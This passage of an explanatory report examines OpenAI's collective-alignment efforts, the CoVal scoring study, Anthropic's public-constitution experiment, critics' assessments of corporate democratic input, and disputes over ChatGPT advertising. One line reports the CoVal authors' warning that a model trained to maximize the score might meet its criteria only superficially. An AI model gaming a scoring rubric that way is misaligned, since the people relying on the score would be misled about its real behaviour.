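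The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new recruits from 31 countries. The test used 140 of the prompts, with three answers to each: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with the crowd's combined ranking was higher, at 0.75 for CoVal-full and 0.76 for CoVal-core. On average, the scores matched that ranking on between two and three of the three comparisons for each prompt.

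The two results are compatible because people disagree. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favors A matches the majority but is wrong about the other 40. CoVal is therefore much better at describing a group than at predicting what a particular person will want.

On the four answers from the original study, the participants' own criteria matched the crowd's ranking only 61% of the time with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core. The Model Spec Ranker had agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI may have calculated the two sets of figures differently, and adding up weights is a crude way to judge an answer. Still, it is odd that a model applying the company's rules would predict people's choices better than their own stated reasons do. This adds to the suspicion that the ranker relied on what it had already learned about human tastes.

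The researchers then scored five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models. All scored above one half, and an internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest. The score is a sum over criteria, so readers can see which criteria caused a difference. In one example, a user wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The chat version of GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria, while the thinking version met all four because it also encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and gave a short script.

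That example also shows how a majority's view can become a standard. One criterion is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another is that it should avoid personal opinions. Many people would support the first, but it takes a side in the dispute the user was asking about and is hard to reconcile with the second. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledged that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They offered the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warned that a model trained to maximize the score might learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially.

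### An earlier model trained on public input

OpenAI used CoVal to score models it had already built, and did not report training one on the results. Anthropic had trained a model on public input in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which Lee mentioned in the 2024 talk. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It trained one model on the resulting principles and another on a list its own staff had written. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

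OpenAI had hoped its grants would allow this kind of comparison between a modified model and an ordinary one. The comparison showed that a company can use public input to train a model without obviously making it less capable. OpenAI's study was broader, with participants in 19 countries, and it changed the rules for a product in everyday use. But the published results don't show whether ChatGPT answers any question differently because of the study.

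### Collective alignment in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in collective alignment and other ways of hearing from the public to keep people in control of AI. It did not announce another survey, a budget or a schedule. Tyna Eloundou, one of the collective alignment team's two original members, contributed to both the August study and CoVal, but it is unclear whether the team still exists as a separate unit.

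Judging by the release notes, OpenAI seems to have revised the Model Spec for other reasons since the survey. It lists updates in October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and mentions collective alignment in none of them. The October update dealt mainly with mental health and emotional reliance on the assistant, and the December one with users under 18. In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on relationships between teenagers and the assistant, and on how the assistant should handle false premises. The notes describe only the main changes, so OpenAI may have made smaller ones based on public input without mentioning them.

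## What outside studies and critics concluded

For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) analyzed OpenAI's call for applications, the ten grant teams' reports, and related publications, videos and press coverage, including the TIME article. After the pilots ended, they contacted every team and heard from six. They held five interviews with members of four teams and exchanged emails with the other two.

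They looked for ideas that the documents took for granted and found six. In most cases they noticed an idea because one team had departed from it.

| What the program took for granted | A project that did something different |
|---|---|
| Participation has to work on a large scale | Deliberation at Scale put people in groups of three or four |
| The public is shaping one general-purpose model | Ubuntu-AI built an image generator with African artists for their own work |
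| One procedure suits every topic and group | Inclusive.AI compared voting methods among people with disabilities in the US and people from the Global South |
| The result should be a set of principles | Case Law for AI Policy collected judgments on cases |
| People should agree on the result | vTaiwan and Chatham House mapped the range of opinions by theme |
| Participants should be a sample of the whole population | Inclusive.AI recruited groups that such samples tend to miss |

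Most of the other projects resembled one another, partly because OpenAI had asked in its call for methods that could scale and had sketched an example based on Polis.

Most of the teams were happy with the experience and said that OpenAI left them alone once it had paid them. But many had the impression that the company was not very interested in their results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. Moats and Ganguly asked OpenAI for comment and had received no response when they wrote, though they noted that it had since involved members of the Case Law and Collective Dialogues teams in its work.

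A sample this small supports the first finding better than the second, because team leaders know whether a funder interfered with their project but can only guess how closely its staff read the reports. Moats and Ganguly also don't say how many people they meant by "many", and with six teams it may have been four or five. Still, the suspicion is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 study, which used none of the voting or discussion methods the teams had built.

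### "Market research"

Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris, of the civic technology organization POPVOX, argued at a conference in London that a process is by definition not democratic unless it is binding. With nothing at stake, Harris said, these exercises are merely "market research". The label fits the August 2025 study fairly well, since OpenAI used people's preferences among answers to revise a product.

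That definition is too strict, though. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, but the government carried out the result anyway, knowing that voters could punish it if it didn't. The people in OpenAI's surveys have no similar way to punish the company.

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell borrows the theorist Hanna Pitkin's comparison of a representative sample to a map. A good sample accurately shows what the public thinks, just as a good map accurately shows a country. But the public did not choose the people in the sample to act on its behalf, and they don't have to answer to anyone afterwards. A company can ignore their conclusions if they are inconvenient.

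*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) disputes a claim it attributes to the philosophers Schuster and Kilov, that current proposals for democratic alignment all use undemocratic procedures. The paper argues that the methods they discuss, such as training a model on written principles, work equally well with rules from experts or from citizens. Whether the outcome is democratic depends on the steps between people's input and the final rules, and at OpenAI the last of those steps is an internal review.

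The best reply to Harris is that binding a company too early can do harm. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, warn that a binding commitment locks in a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or an organized group can manipulate the process. In the August 2025 study, for example, participants preferred more personally tailored political content, and OpenAI would have had to allow it if their preference had been binding. This is a good reason to keep a weak process advisory, but OpenAI designed the process and could have told participants about the risk of mass targeting.

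### Six levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues also offer a way to describe how much decision-making power a company has handed over to a democratic process. They adapted it from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which track how much of the driving the machine has taken over from the person.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The company decides alone. |
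| 1 | Informs the company, which starts the process when it likes, chooses the question and interprets the answer |
| 2 | Produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Produces rules that the company cannot veto, as long as they are feasible and within the agreed scope |
| 4 | Does the same, and starts automatically under set conditions, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
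| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run, within a system of checks and balances |

The paper places Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles at level 1, because Anthropic decided for itself how to edit and use what people wrote. OpenAI's August 2025 study, published later, belongs there too, because it ended in an internal review. OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting proposals, but only after it had seen the proposals.

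OpenAI could reach level 2 with existing technology. It could publish its grounds for a veto in advance, have the public vote on finished wording, as Collective Dialogues did in 2023, and adopt any wording that passed the vote and was not vetoed. Level 3 is harder because outsiders would need to know that the company had kept its word. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare AI companies with online communities that run on blockchains, where a vote can directly trigger a change in the software. No such mechanism links a vote to the training of an AI model, and methods for proving how a developer trained a model are still far from working on the largest systems.

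A body can operate at a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, operates at level 4 because Meta has committed in advance to following its rulings on those posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its level, including how well informed its participants are and how well it resists manipulation.

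The levels also apply to one kind of decision at a time. A company could let the public decide about bedtime stories at level 4 while keeping decisions about releasing new models at level 0, so a claim to have reached a level means little unless it lists the decisions covered.

Among the framework's authors, Ovadya advised OpenAI's program, and Konya, Feng and others were on teams it funded. They have an interest in seeing such processes spread, but that makes their low rating of the early corporate experiments, near the bottom of the scale, more credible.

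### A distraction from regulation

A 2023 commentary in the online publication Democracy Technologies objected to OpenAI's role as sponsor. It argued that few people would trust an oil company to commission the public process that sets the rules for its industry. Even a sponsor that doesn't interfere in the discussions can choose the questions, and OpenAI's examples left out copyright, transparency and the resources AI consumes. The commentary also said that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and that corporate deliberation seemed to be a new form of lobbying, meant to show that technology companies can regulate themselves.

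Moats and Ganguly thought the exercises might be a smokescreen against regulation, but they didn't doubt the good intentions of the teams or of the OpenAI staff who ran the program. Neither they nor the commentary identified a law that the program delayed or weakened, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. But the conflict of interest exists whatever the company's motives.

OpenAI replied that it meant the work to complement regulation. Ovadya and colleagues go further and argue that government action is crucial but insufficient. AI companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster than legislators. Their products also cross borders, and some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons to want public input inside companies as well as laws, but they don't justify replacing laws with public input.

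The pilots may help regulators. The vTaiwan and Chatham House team and the Deliberation at Scale team both saw their methods as a way to start a conversation with government. A public body could also use the open-source code without involving OpenAI.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the answer. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Himmelreich's view that democratizing AI uses up resources and is "morally myopic". Himmelreich would rather make existing administrative and executive processes more democratic, which implies that even a binding vote at OpenAI would be misdirected effort.

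### Principles that settle little

Carl Miller, who worked on the vTaiwan and Chatham House project, told Moats and Ganguly that principles are a good starting point for discussion but unsatisfying for making policy. Moats and Ganguly illustrate the problem with the statement "The wisdom of elders is important." American Republicans and Democrats might both endorse it, but it is hard to see how it would guide a chatbot's response to an everyday request.

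The 2025 forum post makes the same complaint about the principles people wrote for Anthropic, which included "AI should be controlled and have limits." It also criticizes a principle that the AI should say when it doesn't know something, but that instruction is usable, so a short general rule can sometimes be enough.

Another problem is that seeking consensus can leave disputed questions unaddressed. Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley?* describes two statements that were left out of Anthropic's public constitution because participants did not agree on them. The constitution did include clauses against encouraging discrimination by gender or race. Leaving out a disputed statement does not make a model neutral on the dispute, because the model will still answer questions about it, and its answers will depend on its training data and on choices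 the developer has already made.

Using cases instead of a list of principles addresses vagueness. The Case Law team confirmed to Moats and Ganguly that a developer could retrain a model entirely on cases. Someone would still have to decide the cases people disagree on, as OpenAI's staff did when they reworded the Model Spec.

Different communities could instead have different models. Moats and Ganguly suggest that a community could adapt an open-source model to its own tasks and own the result. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also calls for communities to write their own policies, with the caveat that some central control may work for safety. Separate models would reduce the need for everyone to agree, but they are less suitable for rules that protect outsiders, since a political campaign with its own model would have little reason to ban targeted persuasion.

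### Questions OpenAI did not ask

Farrell observed that OpenAI asked for help with questions that AI companies find a nuisance but avoided those central to its profits, such as who decides when to release a new version and who gets the money. Moats and Ganguly found that only Ubuntu-AI tried to work out how the people affected could share in ownership. Its system would trace a generated image back to the artists whose work it drew on, so they could be credited or paid.

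In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify the decisions in an AI system's development on which the public could have a say. The earliest is whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Later ones include what data to collect, how to label it and what goal to set for the system. Few people could choose between technical designs, but people may care about a design's environmental impact or whether anyone can explain its decisions. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers have not tried it out with members of the public.

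Allen and colleagues lend some support to OpenAI's choice to start with model behavior. They think it is probably infeasible to gather meaningful public input on the huge body of text used in the first stage of training, and that a model's values are better suited to community decisions. They also think public input could be valuable in setting the test results a model must achieve before release, although the technical side of that decision limits how much control the public could have.

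Ovadya and colleagues argue that the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. Their examples include safety thresholds for releasing more capable models and major changes to models that people depend on emotionally. By this standard, the case for a public vote is much stronger for the release of a powerful model than for the wording of a rule on political speeches.

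A company that sets the questions can also miss problems it would want to know about. Moats and Ganguly held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts, and had them use ChatGPT to write quizzes. The researchers expected culturally foreign examples, such as a grammar question about a fox, to cause trouble, but a teacher told them this would be no barrier. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes across the country, students would learn to predict the questions. A few teachers cannot represent a whole profession, but this concern would probably not have come up if the researchers had only asked them to rank answers.

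### Advertising and a resignation

Perrigo had asked what would happen if financial incentives conflicted with what the public wanted. OpenAI has since come under financial pressure to act against at least one stated preference of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2024, he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling." *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites that remark and internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on its free and $8-a-month versions of ChatGPT.

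Zoë Hitzig, CoVal's first author, resigned from OpenAI on 9 February, the month after the dataset came out. She had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. Hitzig feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but thought the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

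Hitzig's essay is relevant to how long a company's promise to consult the public might last. Hitzig recalled that Facebook once promised users could vote on changes to its policies, and later abolished the votes. The essay does not mention CoVal or collective alignment, so it is not an insider's assessment of either.

One of her proposals was a board of independent experts and user representatives, with binding authority over which conversations a company may use for targeted ads. She cited German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Such a board would have at least level 3 power over a question that directly affects revenue, well beyond anything OpenAI has tried.

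OpenAI responded that it would label the ads clearly, place them below ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Altman defended the ads as a way to offer AI to people who can't afford a subscription, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig agreed that ads are not immoral in themselves and can help pay for wider access, but she disagreed with the company about whether the safeguards would last without outside enforcement.

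The episode confirms only part of Perrigo's worry. It shows that commercial pressure affects OpenAI's decisions, but OpenAI had not asked about advertising in its published surveys, so it did not overrule a public decision. Many users might well prefer ads to a monthly fee. The proposals OpenAI declined or deferred in 2025, on tailored political content and erotica, might even have brought it more business. Nobody has yet seen how OpenAI would respond to a public request that clearly cost it money, because it has not invited one in its surveys.

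### Adoption by 2026

When VentureBeat asked in January 2024 whether the Collective Alignment team was more than a publicity stunt, Eloundou admitted that many people would call its goal a "moonshot" and promised to give it "our best shot." Lee compared the work to democracy, which takes continual effort and is never finished.

Scholars writing in 2026 saw little sign that such work had changed who makes decisions about AI models. Allen and colleagues concluded in August that the major companies had clearly explored efforts to democratize alignment, but that these efforts did not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". *Positive Alignment* describes a "democratic deficit" in which a handful of scientists largely determine the values of leading models, and notes that developers have tried few institutional arrangements at scale. Bachmann and colleagues found that a small number of people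 still make the important design choices.

These are brief judgments in papers that propose alternatives, and none of the papers measured adoption systematically. Allen and colleagues discuss OpenAI's 2023 grants but not the change it made to the Model Spec in 2025. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic also used one clause from its public experiment to train a model it released. Companies have therefore adopted some public input, but these examples are small, and in each the company chose what to keep.

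Researchers disagree about whether companies will ever go further. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power can benefit a company, because it is less damaging than forced reorganization or a collapse in public trust. They don't estimate the damage in either case. Allen and colleagues see no strong incentive for AI companies to give up control of their models, and point out that unusual corporate structures meant to serve the public have proved vulnerable to investors and suppliers of computing power. Altman's return in 2023, after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, fits their account.
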